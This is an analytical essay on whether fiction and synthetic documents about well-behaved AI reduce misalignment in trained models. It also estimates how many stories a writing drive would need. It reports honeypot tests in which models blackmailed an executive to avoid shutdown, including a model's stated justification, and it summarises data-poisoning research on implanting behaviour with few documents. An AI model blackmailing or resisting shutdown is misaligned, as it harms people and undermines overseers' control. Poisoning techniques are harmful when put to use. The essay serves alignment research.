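The clearest evidence that fiction can improve a commercial model's behaviour comes from Anthropic, which trained versions of Claude on 14 million tokens of stories about a well-behaved AI. That is about a fifth of what the example mass drive would produce, and far less than the 500 million tokens of short documents that Geodesic added at the end of training.

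*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the stories as one of several attempts to stop Claude from blackmailing people in tests. Most of the others used no fiction, and at least one of them worked better with fewer tokens. A language model wrote all the stories, and Anthropic chose when to train Claude on them, so the experiment does not test what volunteers could achieve by posting stories online.

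### The blackmail and sabotage tests

In the best-known test, the model has access to the email of an invented company called Summit Bridge. The messages show that an executive named Kyle is about to shut the model down and that he is having an affair. The model can accept the shutdown, object through normal channels or threaten to expose the affair. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026), Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed Kyle in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta did so in 80%.

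Two similar tests give the model a chance to sabotage research or to frame someone for a crime. Researchers call all three "honeypots" because each offers the model a harmful way to reach its goal. They are harder to recognize as tests than Geodesic's two-choice questions, since the model has to find the opportunity itself and then act on it.

The tests are still artificial. The designers gave the model a goal, a threat and a means of doing harm, and Anthropic says it has not seen this behaviour in real use. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team who said the point of the exercise was to have results "visceral enough to land with people", policymakers in particular. A staged test can still show whether a dose of text had an effect if both models are tested the same way, but it can't show how much safer the model would be in an ordinary office.

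### How synthetic document fine-tuning works

Anthropic used synthetic document fine-tuning, which means further training on machine-written documents that resemble pretraining text. The story experiment had four steps:

1. A language model wrote the stories.
2. The researchers took a base model and trained it to predict the text of the stories, token by token, as in pretraining.
3. They fine-tuned it on a general set of chat transcripts so that it could hold a conversation.
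4. They ran the honeypot tests and compared the results with those of a model that had skipped the second step.

The researchers generated the stories by prompting a base model with Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should think and behave. They added that Anthropic had asked Claude for fiction about superintelligent AI and that one of the resulting stories followed. They then gave a title and a length, and the base model wrote the story. The prompt did not mention blackmail or sabotage.

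Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5 or the base models behind them. Anthropic had pretrained both models before it published the blackmail scenario, so their pretraining data could not have included descriptions of the test.

Kutasov and colleagues also tested whether format mattered by turning documents about the constitution into chats, in which a user asks about Claude's values and Claude answers with the same information. Models trained on the documents recalled the constitution better than models trained on the chats, and made up fewer facts about it. The researchers suggest that models are used to learning facts from documents, while chats mainly teach them how to use facts they have already learned. If so, publishing text in ordinary formats is a reasonable way to teach a model about an AI character.

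### What the stories did on their own

Kutasov and colleagues report that training on the 14 million tokens of stories significantly lowered the misalignment rate across the honeypot tests, but they show the size of the drop only in a chart. Both models had the same fine-tuning in the third step, so the stories probably caused the difference.

This is a much better result than Geodesic got from its two far larger collections of fiction. The experiments differ in too many ways to identify one reason, but several differences favoured Anthropic's stories. Anthropic's models were probably much larger than Geodesic's. The model that wrote the stories was given the constitution and asked to portray an AI that embodied it, while many of Geodesic's texts were old novels with an AI companion added. Anthropic also trained its model on the stories in a separate stage, shortly before chat training, whereas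 Geodesic mixed its fiction into 50 billion tokens of other text.

The comparison model had only light general fine-tuning, without the full safety training of a released Claude, so there was a lot of bad behaviour for the stories to correct. The same 14 million tokens might make little difference to a model that already rarely misbehaves.

### The larger mixture

Anthropic's most quoted figure, a fall in the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, comes from a different experiment. In that experiment, Anthropic trained a model on a large collection of documents about the constitution, together with fictional stories. Most of the documents imitated online material such as blog posts and podcast transcripts. Claude planned about a hundred types of document, divided them into several thousand subtypes, then drafted, revised and scored the documents so that the researchers could discard the weak ones.

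Kutasov and colleagues do not state the size of the mixture that reached 19%. The closest figure they give is for a collection of more than 300 million tokens, including some stories, which lowered the blackmail rate from over 60% to 25%. When they tested collections of different sizes, the rate was still falling at 350 million tokens. The smaller collections were not random samples of the larger ones, so this trend partly reflects differences in content. The mixture that reached 19% was probably about as large as the collection that reached 25%, which would make it at least twenty times the size of the story experiment.

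The fiction's contribution is clearer from another comparison, in which the researchers added about 12,000 stories, or 30 million tokens, to the constitutional documents. This cut the rates of blackmail and other honeypot behaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3 compared with the documents alone. A model that misbehaved in 30% of runs after training on the documents would misbehave in 10% to 23% after training on the stories too.

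The stories seem to have had a large effect for their length. The 300 million tokens of documents and stories cut blackmail by a factor of about 2.4, and adding another 30 million tokens of fiction had an effect of roughly the same order. However, 30 million tokens of some other new kind of text might also have helped, and the researchers do not report that comparison.

These 12,000 stories averaged about 1,900 words and were also quite specialised. Many were about ordinary but difficult conversations with users, in which the AI character set boundaries, dealt with self-criticism and stayed calm while the narration described its thoughts and reasons. Anthropic hoped that a model which had learned about people from human writing would apply the same idea of good mental health to itself. Kutasov and colleagues are unsure whether the stories needed this content, and say that any stories about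 a kind and ethical AI might be enough. This matters for a writing contest because it's much easier to ask people for a story about a kind AI than for one that demonstrates a list of psychological skills.

### What survived reinforcement learning

The effect would be of little use to a company if later training erased it. Kutasov and colleagues tested whether it would last, using four versions of a smaller Claude model. One had only general fine-tuning, and the other three were first trained on constitutional documents and then fine-tuned in different ways. All four then went through reinforcement learning, in which a model gets rewards for good answers, on tasks about avoiding harm.

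The versions that behaved better at the start stayed ahead throughout, on both the honeypots and a broader automated audit. The researchers conclude that the documents and the reinforcement learning strengthened each other's effects. They do not report what percentage of the effect survived, and none of the four versions was trained on stories alone, so there is no separate figure for how well the effect of the 14-million-token dose lasts.

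The choice of tasks also made the documents' effect more likely to last. Anthropic picked tasks aimed at harmlessness because they were the most likely to reduce misbehaviour, but companies also reward models for solving problems and completing work. In one transcript in the post, a model justifies blackmail on the grounds that it cannot serve its assigned goal if someone shuts it down. Training that strongly rewards reaching goals might therefore weaken the documents' effect.

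OpenAI came closer to testing this, because its reinforcement learning was on mathematics and code. Afterwards, the copy trained on Geodesic's good documents still did better on the blackmail test than the copy trained on harmful ones, though blackmail was the only one of the seven conversation tests on which behaviour did not improve during reinforcement learning. This partly supports Anthropic's claim that the effect lasts, at least for blackmail, although Anthropic used different documents.

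### Advice that worked with less text

Kutasov and colleagues got a larger measured effect from much less text when they trained Claude to give ethical advice. They had first generated tens of thousands of scenarios resembling the honeypots and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 responses in which it resisted the temptation. That training used 30 million tokens and lowered the model's average misalignment rate only from 22% to 15%.

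The next version used responses in which Claude also thought through its values and the reasons for refusing. With roughly the same number of tokens, the rate fell to about 3%. Increasing the collection to 85 million tokens lowered it to about 1%.

The advice collection matched that with 3 million tokens. In these conversations, a user faces the dilemma and Claude helps them think it through. In one, the person responsible for defending a power grid against hackers asks whether automated systems should act more often without human approval. Claude discusses the risks and suggests ways to respond faster without giving up human control.

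The quality of the answers mattered a lot. Claude wrote a first response to each user and then revised it using the relevant part of the constitution. When the researchers left out the revision, the misalignment rate was 19%, hardly better than with no advice training. Two collections of similar size on the same subjects can therefore have very different effects, so a token count is a poor guide to what a collection of stories would do.

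The model trained on advice also did better on a broader audit than the one trained on 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. Similarly, among Anthropic's released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on test-like scenarios and almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved more often than later models in situations unlike the tests.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter version for the public, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero for blackmail. This is weak evidence for the stories, because Haiku 4.5 had also trained on test-like scenarios, and later models were trained with a combination of documents, advice and more varied reinforcement learning. The Next Web described the remedy as stories in which AI characters face similar traps and choose differently. This conflates the stories, which were not specifically about such traps, with the separate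 collection of test-like scenarios.

The 3 million tokens were examples of Claude answering users, and the model learned from them during fine-tuning. A writer could put a conversation about an ethical dilemma into a story, with the AI as the adviser. The story would contain the same kind of reasoning, but nobody has tested whether training on it would work as well.

### Whether science fiction caused the blackmail

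Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the blackmail. Anthropic's safety training might have accidentally rewarded it, training for other skills might have had a bad side effect, or the safety training might have left a gap that the model filled with what it had learned in pretraining. They favour the third. At the time, most of the safety training was ordinary chat, with very little practice at using tools or acting independently.

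They offer three pieces of evidence. More of the earlier kind of safety training barely lowered the rate in a smaller model. In one of the sabotage tests, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude, as if it had stopped playing the character Anthropic had trained. Training on good stories changed behavior even though the later fine-tuning stayed the same.

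Anthropic went further in a post on X, saying it believed the blackmail came from online writing that "portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (Euronews, 2026). Critics replied that the research doesn't show this, and they are right on that narrow point. The experiments support the view that pretraining matters, but they don't separate the effect of AI-doom fiction from that of the other training text. The model could have learned about blackmail from novels about cornered politicians or angry employees. The scenario also includes an affair and an approaching deadline, and thriller readers would expect a character to use those details.

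The good stories reduced blackmail, but this does not show what caused it either, because a remedy can work without reversing the cause. The advice conversations also reduced blackmail, and nobody has concluded that the model blackmailed Kyle because it had seen too few of them.

Defenders of Anthropic's explanation can reasonably reply that if 14 million tokens about fictional AIs can change the model's behaviour, the much larger amount of existing text about fictional AIs could plausibly have done so too. The name test fits this explanation, but also a simpler one, that safety training had attached good behaviour to the name "Claude" and not to AIs in general.

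A direct test would be to train two models that differ only in whether their training data includes AI-doom fiction, then put both through the blackmail scenario. Kutasov and colleagues did not do this. The nearest substitutes gave conflicting results. Tice and colleagues improved a small model's answers by removing nearly all text about AI, including fiction, from its training data. But OpenAI's copy trained on an extra 340 million tokens about harmful AIs did no worse on the blackmail test than the copy trained on no extra documents. This counts against the simplest version of the claim, although both copies had already been trained on internet text about evil machines.

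Hopeful stories could help regardless of what caused the blackmail. The case for discouraging AI-doom fiction depends on the cause, and the evidence for that case is much weaker.

### Model Spec Midtraining

A second experiment suggests that tens of millions of tokens can be enough, but only with the right training afterwards. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a "model spec", a written description of how a model should behave, and then fine-tuned the models on short conversations that followed the spec.

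The first test of the idea used a question with no moral stakes. Two copies of a small Llama model read documents about different specs. One spec explained a set of cheese preferences by a liking for affordable things, and the other explained them by a liking for American things. Both copies then trained on the same conversations about cheese. Because they had read different documents, the first copy came to prefer cheaper options in art and transport, while the second gave more pro-American answers about politics.

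For the safety test, the researchers used 41 million tokens of documents and an email scenario similar to Anthropic's, in which a model that learns it may be replaced can leak secrets or endanger an employee. After training on the documents and fine-tuning on conversations that included written reasoning, the average misalignment rate fell from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning without the documents left the rates at 48% and 14%. Neither the documents nor the fine-tuning alone lowered the rates as far as the two combined, so the 41 million tokens don't explain the entire fall.

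The documents mainly reduced the amount of fine-tuning needed. With them, Qwen2.5-32B needed about a fortieth as many example conversations to reach the same rate. This advantage can disappear when examples are plentiful. Given enough conversations with written reasoning, Qwen3-32B reached a rate close to zero with or without the documents, and a large company can easily produce that many conversations.

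The spec also suited the test unusually well, because it dealt directly with self-preservation and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence to explain why a model should be calm about being replaced. Anthropic's stories were less closely related to blackmail. In the online discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining*, one of the researchers added that the models in the safety test had learned to follow instructions before they were trained on the documents. The method normally starts from a base model, as Anthropic's story experiment did.

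Baines and colleagues found weaker results for rules that appeared in the documents but not in the fine-tuning examples. After training on 190 million tokens of documents about their shipping charter, their largest model followed two such rules 53% of the time, up from 19%. A 27-billion-parameter model improved only from 26% to 37%. In a second setting, with an invented version of Python, fine-tuning made models less likely to follow the rules that appeared only in the documents.

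A team at Google DeepMind tried a similar approach with Gemini 3 Flash, using documents that described Gemini as having certain good traits. This improved results on most of its safety tests but not all. The team saw no benefit for weeks, and early attempts often damaged the model's other abilities. The model could also recite the traits before it reliably showed them in conversation. One suspected problem was a recurring plot in the documents, in which a character criticises Gemini and then suddenly realises that it was right. Contest entries could easily repeat a plot in the same way if they all answered the same prompt.

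### The dose in human stories

At 4 tokens for every 3 words, 14 million tokens is 10.5 million words, or 2,100 stories of 5,000 words. The token count is Anthropic's, but the conversion and the story length are assumptions. At 1.2 to 1.5 tokens per word, the total would be between about 1,900 and 2,300 stories. If the stories were as short as those in Anthropic's second collection, the total would be about 5,600.

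The table converts the other doses in the same way. Only the second and third rows are entirely fiction.

| Text | Tokens | Same length in 5,000-word stories | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical advice | 3 million | 450 | 22% to about 1%, average of three honeypots |
| Stories alone | 14 million | 2,100 | Significant fall |
| Stories added to constitutional documents | 30 million | 4,500 | Further cut by a factor of 1.3 to 3 |
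| Model spec documents | 41 million | 6,150 | 68% to 5%, with fine-tuning |
| Test-like scenarios with reasoning | 85 million | 12,750 | 22% to about 1%, average of three honeypots |
| Constitutional documents with some stories | Over 300 million | Over 45,000 | Over 60% to 25%, blackmail |

People could write 2,100 stories. That is 21 example contests, or just over a quarter of the entries that the Commonwealth prize received in 2026. It is also about one in every thousand new works on Archive of Our Own in a year. But it is far more than any contest about AI with a public count has drawn. If only a tenth to a half of the entries showed an AI behaving well, organisers would need between 4,200 and 21,000 entries to get 2,100 such stories.

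Getting the stories to the model in the same way is harder. Anthropic trained its model on all 14 million tokens in a separate stage, but stories on the open web would normally be scattered through trillions of tokens of pretraining text, and a developer would have to repeat them heavily to compensate. A developer could avoid losses from crawling and filtering by downloading a finished collection and using it late in training. If the developer had to pick the stories out of an already filtered web corpus, people would have to publish between about 5,700 and 140,000 stories for 2,100 to be there, at survival rates of 37% and 1.5% respectively.

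It is also unclear whether a human story would have as much effect as one of Anthropic's. A machine can refer to the constitution on every page, and few contest entrants would want to write that way. People might write more varied stories, though, and Kutasov and colleagues found variety to be important. To avoid repetition, they had to ban names such as Chen, Sarah and Emily in their instructions for writing documents.

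## Whether the share or the absolute number of documents matters

Geodesic pretrained its models on 500 billion tokens, and a medium-sized commercial run uses thirty times as many. To estimate how many documents about well-behaved AIs a commercial model would need, we have to know how that number grows with the amount of training text. There are two simple possibilities. Under the share rule, the effect depends on the fraction of the training text that shows AIs behaving well, so a developer who trains on ten times as much text needs ten times as many of these documents. Under the count rule, the effect depends only on the number of these documents, regardless of how much other text the model is trained on.

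### One dose, scaled both ways

Tice and colleagues added 5 billion tokens of good documents to their 500 billion, a share of about 1%, and saw a large fall in the misalignment rate. For a run of 15 trillion tokens, the two rules give

- share rule: 1% × 15 trillion = 150 billion tokens
- count rule: 5 billion tokens, as before

The truth could also lie between these two cases. Purely as an illustration, the middle row of the table assumes that the dose grows with the square root of the training run's size.

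| Rule | Tokens needed | Share of 15 trillion | Same length in 5,000-word stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share rule | 150 billion | 1% | 22.5 million |
| Square root | 27 billion | 0.18% | 4.1 million |
| Count rule | 5 billion | 0.033% | 750,000 |

The share rule would require more stories than there are works on Archive of Our Own. If creative writing makes up 1.9% of the run, as in the corpus of Wettig and colleagues, the 150 billion tokens required would equal more than half of the run's creative writing. For a large run of 36 trillion tokens, the share rule requires 360 billion tokens, while the count rule still requires 5 billion.

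The last column treats a token in a long story as equal to a token in a short document. But the research behind the count rule is based on counts of documents. Geodesic generated 14.9 million documents totaling about 11 billion tokens, or roughly 740 tokens each, while the ones OpenAI tested were longer. At Geodesic's average length, five billion tokens is about 6.8 million documents. If a 5,000-word story teaches a model no more than one of these short documents does, even the count rule would require about 6.8 million stories.

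### Why a fixed number can be enough

The count rule comes from research on data poisoning, in which someone slips harmful documents into a model's training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that a few hundred documents could implant a narrow behaviour in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The number needed hardly changed with model size, although the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much ordinary text as the smallest. Those few hundred documents contained fewer tokens than the example contest.

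There are reasons to doubt that models learn kindness the same way, though that would be very good news for contest organisers. The behaviour in the study was a fixed response to a particular phrase, and Anthropic, which took part, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviours. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the behaviour survives realistic post-training.

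If a rare phrase appears only in the added documents, the model learns what follows it from those documents alone, and another trillion tokens of recipes and news won't change that. But a larger corpus will usually contain more text about how AIs behave, much of it showing them behaving badly. In Geodesic's pretraining data, the AI blocklist flagged roughly nine tokens for every token of good documents. If it flagged the same share of a 15-trillion-token run, there would be about 280 flagged tokens for every token of a fixed 5-billion-token dose of good documents.

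This argument has two weak points. First, Tice and colleagues added good documents both to ordinary training text and to text with the flagged material removed, and the models did about equally well. So the competing text seems to have made little difference at nine to one. It might matter at 280 to one, but nobody has checked. Second, the competing text may grow more slowly than the corpus, as AI fiction probably does. If it did not grow at all, the balance of text about AI would stay the same, and the count rule would be a better approximation.

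A disposition is also broader than a response to one phrase, because it has to show up in conversations, coding tasks and situations that none of the documents described. Broader lessons tend to take more examples. In *Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning* (2026), a small model learned a simple rule from a few hundred sentences but needed thousands to learn a rule about moving words within a sentence. Good character is far more complex than either rule, so a few hundred stories is probably too low an estimate even if the count rule is right.

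### How often a model must see a fact

Research on factual knowledge also seems at first to support the count rule. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) reports on 360-million-parameter models trained on invented facts that were repeated different numbers of times. Accuracy rose steeply over the first 300 exposures and levelled off near 1,000. The paper also cites work by Allen-Zhu and Li in which 1,000 exposures gave near-perfect memorisation.

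A thousand exposures are not always enough, though. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu et al., 2025) mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text in varying proportions. Each biography gave a person's birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer, in wording that changed from one appearance to the next. The researchers then asked the models to complete sentences about these people.

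Models with 70 million parameters learned almost nothing from 320,000 biographies when the biographies made up 25% or less of the training text. Their accuracy began to rise steadily only when that share exceeded 30%. Models with 410 million parameters had four times as many biographies to learn, and their accuracy jumped from near zero at a 30% share to about 80% at a 40% share.

Longer training did not help the models below the threshold. At a share of 20%, accuracy stayed near zero even after training the smaller model on each biography about 3,000 times and the larger model on each about 200 times. This is the clearest evidence against the idea that only the absolute number matters, at least for facts.

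Gu and colleagues explain the threshold by comparing a model to someone packing a knapsack. A model can store a limited amount, and it reduces its prediction errors most by storing whatever comes up most often. If a biography is too rare, using the same capacity for common patterns in web text reduces errors more. Once the biographies are frequent enough to be worth storing, the model learns many of them quickly.

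Shares of 20% to 40% are far more than the example mass drive could supply, but they were split among hundreds of thousands of separate biographies. At 30%, each of the 320,000 biographies made up about one part in a million of the training text. The example drive would make up about four parts in a million of a 15-trillion-token run, before any losses. If all its stories taught the model one simple fact, the drive might be above the threshold. Good character is more complex than that, but the comparison shows that a tiny share need not rule out learning.

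The same researchers found that a model could learn more from a smaller collection. When they kept just over half of the 1.28 million biographies, so that each one appeared more often, accuracy rose from near zero to about 40%. When they kept 62.5%, accuracy was still near zero. In another test, on real biographies from Wikipedia, adding short summaries of the key facts increased the number of facts learned by up to twenty times. For a writing drive, this suggests asking for many different stories about a few kinds of good behaviour, because a model might learn none of the virtues if the drive covered every one only once. It also suggests asking writers to state the AI's choice plainly somewhere in each story.

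### Larger models can learn from smaller shares

The threshold also depends on the size of the model. After storing the common patterns, a larger model has more room left for rare ones. Gu and colleagues found that the frequency a fact needs falls as a power of model size:

frequency needed ∝ 1 ÷ (number of parameters)^1.15

If a developer makes both the model and its training run twenty times larger, the frequency needed falls about 32-fold, so the number of appearances needed falls by a little over a third. That is close to a fixed number, even though the underlying rule is about frequency. Souly and colleagues mostly increased the model and the run together, so their main result fits both a fixed-count rule and a frequency threshold that falls with scale.

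Commercial developers do not always increase both. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the share needed to change a disposition falls with model size at the same rate as it does for facts. Starting from Geodesic's 1% in a model with 6.9 billion parameters, a 15-trillion-token run would need

- about 126 billion tokens for a model with 8 billion parameters, the size of Meta's Llama 3 8B
- about 3 billion tokens for a model with 200 billion parameters

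The result is close to the share rule for the small model and slightly below the count rule for the large one. These figures are extrapolated from a slope for memorised facts to a different kind of learning and to much larger models, and nobody has shown that 1% was the least that would have worked for Geodesic. Still, they suggest that which rule holds for a 15-trillion-token run may depend on the model's size.

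Differences in model size do not explain all the conflicting results. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into training runs of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. The insertions totalled 79.9 million tokens, slightly more than the mass drive. They made up 0.08% of the shorter run and 0.016% of the longer one. Models of the same size remembered the insertions less well after the longer run, as the share rule predicts. But when Souly and colleagues kept model size fixed and varied the amount of ordinary text fourfold, the outcome still depended on the number of documents rather than their share.

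The most likely explanation is that the models had to learn different things. Thousands of passages compete for space with each other and with the rest of the corpus, while a single response to a single phrase takes up almost none. A disposition might be closer to the single response, since a model could store a general tendency in less space than thousands of biographies. However, the disposition also has to compete with other text about AI.

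### Timing and dilution

Neither rule accounts for when a model trains on the documents, which can matter a great deal. Wei and colleagues trained six models with the insertions at different points in the run and found that models could forget text once it stopped appearing. *LMEnt* (2025) also finds that frequency alone doesn't determine which facts a model retains. Its models learned some facts that appeared ten times or fewer and forgot others that appeared more than a thousand times. They learned the highest percentage of facts near the end of training. Stories that appear only early in a run may therefore have little effect by the end, even if there are many of them.

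In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, beginning with text that a filter had rated safe. For some models, they added harmful passages rewritten with warnings, along with examples of refusals, either from the start or after 20% or 60% of the run. Other models never received this material.

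With ordinary text generation, the base models that started on the material 20% or 60% of the way through training were the least likely to go along with harmful requests, and those that never had it did worst. But starting at the beginning worked best with a generation method that steers away from passages the model has learned to recognise as harmful. After extra training on mathematics, an early start also did well with ordinary generation.

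Starting later also reduced the dose. A model given the safety material from 60% of the way through the run trained with it for the last 240 billion tokens, while one given it from the beginning trained with it for all 600 billion. The smaller dose sometimes gave the better result, which neither rule predicts. Since Sam and colleagues changed timing and dose together, their experiment can't show how much each contributed. It also tested whether models refuse dangerous requests, so the results may not carry over to stories about an AI's motives.

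Adding other text can strengthen an effect instead of diluting it or leaving it unchanged. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that in fine-tuning, adding clean examples to a fixed number of examples of an unwanted persona sometimes made the model show the persona more often. This is a reason to distrust any formula that depends on a single number, whether the share or the absolute number of documents. Fine-tuning uses far less text than pretraining, so the result is no reason to expect hopeful stories to work better in a larger corpus.

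### What researchers have measured for dispositions

No study found so far has measured whether the share or the number of documents matters for a general disposition in a model as large as those leading companies release. Tice and colleagues list as an open question whether a fixed quantity of data is enough to influence how a model expects AIs to behave. The case study in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measured how much computing power it takes to make text classifiers robust, not how much training text it takes to change a disposition.

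The smaller studies point in different directions. *Bioalignment* (2026) tried to correct a preference for synthetic over biological systems in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. Its results are unusual in showing the effect of several doses:

| Tokens of training text | Shift towards biological systems |
|---|---|
| 5.5 million | 0.132 |
| 11 million | 0.182 |
| 16.5 million | 0.170 |
| 22 million | 0.173 |

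The smallest dose, 5.5 million tokens, produced almost three-quarters of the largest shift, and doubling the dose from 11 to 22 million tokens added nothing. This fits the hope that the first few million tokens produce most of the effect, and the doses are similar to the 14 million tokens of stories that Anthropic used. But the experiment gave additional training to an existing model and varied only the size of the collection, so it can't show what effect the same 5.5 million tokens would have among trillions of others.

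Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that text making up a fixed share of the pretraining data shifted a general preference by roughly the same amount in base models from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, though larger models kept less of the shift after instruction training. The larger models had longer training runs, which included more of this text in total. If only the number of documents mattered, these models should have shifted further, unless the effect had already reached its limit. This is the best evidence that the share matters for something like a disposition, though a preference between two companies is much narrower than an AI's character. A theoretical paper, *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026), adds that a model's sensitivity to a given share changes with its size and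 over the course of training, so the share needed for a given effect may not be fixed.

Baines and colleagues tested the largest models, with up to about 110 billion parameters, and varied the dose from 1 million to 1 billion tokens. They mixed their documents with an equal amount of ordinary text, so the share was half at every dose. Their experiments therefore can't show whether the share or the absolute number of documents matters either.

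A direct test would keep the good documents fixed and vary only the amount of ordinary text around them. If the misalignment rate stayed the same as the run grew, only the number of good documents would matter for that model. If the rate moved back towards its level without the documents, their share would matter. A second set of runs could keep the share fixed, and both sets would need to include several model sizes. At Geodesic's cost of about $35,000 for 550 billion tokens, a 2-trillion-token run with a model of the same size would cost around $130,000. A well-funded research group could afford that, but a 15-trillion-token run would cost nearly $1 million even at that size, and far more for a model as large as commercial ones.

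## How heavily human stories would have to be weighted

If a developer wants a model to train on more hopeful AI fiction than people have written, the simplest remedy is to show the model each story many times. Rearranging the formula for the share gives the number of passes this would take, where one pass means that the model trains on every surviving story once:

passes = target dose ÷ (tokens written × survival rate)

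The example contest comes to 666,667 tokens. If every story were kept, a dose of 14 million tokens would take 21 passes through the stories (14,000,000 ÷ 666,667).

The table applies the formula to four doses. The largest, 150 billion tokens, applies the 1% share Geodesic used to a medium-sized run of 15 trillion tokens. The second is the 5 billion tokens Geodesic added in pretraining, the right target under the count rule. The third is Geodesic's midtraining dose, and the last is the amount of fiction Anthropic used late in training. The "crawled" columns use the survival rates of 37% and 1.5% estimated earlier for stories left on the open web.

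| Target dose | Contest, full survival | Mass drive, full survival | Contest, crawled | Mass drive, crawled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 billion (1% of pretraining) | 225,000 | 2,250 | 610,000 to 15 million | 6,100 to 150,000 |
| 5 billion (fixed dose in pretraining) | 7,500 | 75 | 20,000 to 500,000 | 200 to 5,000 |
| 500 million (midtraining) | 750 | 7.5 | 2,000 to 50,000 | 20 to 500 |
| 14 million (late stage) | 21 | 0.21 | 57 to 1,400 | 0.57 to 14 |

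A number below 1 means that people have written more than the dose requires. The drive has nearly five times as much text as the late dose requires, so a developer could use about a fifth of its stories and show the model each one once. For a large run of 36 trillion tokens, every figure in the first row is 2.4 times as high.

In the full-survival columns, the developer downloads the finished collection. In the other columns, the developer has to find the surviving stories among trillions of tokens of other text before repeating them, and the table does not include that work.

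The formula also counts the thousandth pass as much as the first, so the number of passes it gives for a nominal dose can be far more than a model benefits from.

### What another pass is worth

The standard estimate of how repeated text compares with new text comes from Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, the largest with almost 9 billion parameters, on either repeated text or the same amount of new text. They then compared the models' loss, which is their error in predicting text they had not been trained on. A model trained on four passes over 44 billion tokens had a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained on 178 billion new tokens. More passes kept helping up to about 16, and then the gains faded quickly.

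They fitted a formula to these results. In a slightly simplified form, *n* passes over a collection are worth as much as one pass over a fresh collection this many times as long:

1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−(*n* − 1)/15))

Four passes over a collection are worth 3.7 fresh collections, 16 passes are worth 10.5, and 100 passes are worth just under 16, which is the limit for any number of passes.

On this basis, the contest's text can never be worth more than about 10.7 million fresh tokens, however often it is repeated, so it can't match Anthropic's 14 million. The 21 passes in the table would be worth only 8 million. The mass drive's text can never be worth more than about 1.1 billion, so it can't match either pretraining dose. It can match the midtraining dose of 500 million, but that would take about 9.5 passes instead of the table's 7.5.

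Even the ceiling of 16 is optimistic, because the formula assumes that extra passes never do harm. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports that when a model repeated a chosen kind of text too many times, its loss began to rise instead of levelling off. Muennighoff and colleagues had also seen this in models that made 44 passes. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026), about a quarter of the repeated runs that could be compared with a single pass over the same text did worse than that pass.

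Chai and Xiong also found that the useful number of passes depends on how many tokens a model trains on per parameter. A second pass was worth 87% to 102% as much as new text in all their main tests. Repeated text fell to half the value of new text after four or five passes in models with up to 20 training tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes in models with 300. Commercial models often train on more than that. Meta's Llama 3 8B, for example, had nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter, so more passes might be useful for it, though nobody has tested the pattern at that ratio.

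### Repeating one source among many

Muennighoff and colleagues repeated all of a model's training text. A developer who upweighted hopeful fiction would repeat only a small part of the training text, and recent research suggests that a model can tolerate more repetition in that case.

For *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), Sedova, Seto and colleagues trained more than 2,000 models on a scarce kind of text mixed with plentiful ordinary text. In their main experiment, the scarce text was German and the ordinary text was English. The best number of passes over the German text rose with the length of training and reached 15 to 20. The researchers attribute this to the steady supply of new English text, which keeps the model from fitting the repeated German too closely.

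One of their experiments is close in size to using the mass drive in midtraining. They had 50 million tokens of German, and a model with 539 million parameters did best when German made up 1.9% of its training text. The model trained on about 100 tokens per parameter, or 54 billion in total, so about a billion of those were German, which is 20 passes over the German text. The drive has 67 million tokens, and Geodesic's midtraining stage had 50 billion. To make up 1% of that stage, the drive's text would need 7.5 passes, well under the 20 that worked best for German.

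The comparison is encouraging but inexact. Sedova and colleagues trained small models from scratch, and larger models began to overfit sooner. Their test was also how well a model predicted German, and a model could get better at predicting stories about kind AIs without becoming kind itself.

Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) found a lower limit on useful repetition in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*. They mixed ordinary web text with mathematics, code, Wikipedia or medical text, and tried between one and seven passes over the chosen source. About five passes worked best for mathematics, and fewer for the other three. The best number rose slightly in larger models when the researchers lengthened the training in proportion. Their chosen source was much larger relative to the run than any collection of stories would be. Before any repetition, it made up 2.5% to 10% of the training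 text, while the German text made up about 0.1%. That may explain some of the disagreement, although within the team's range the best number of passes hardly changed with the amount of unique text.

It is hard to say how much repetition fiction could take, because two studies disagree about predictable text and neither tested stories about AI. Li and colleagues found that text that is easier for a model to predict (text with a lower loss) could take more repetition. Fiction is usually harder to predict than mathematics, so by that rule it should be repeated less. But Chai and Xiong, who trained models on one source at a time, found that repetition did more harm when the text was predictable, and they advise repeating such text less.

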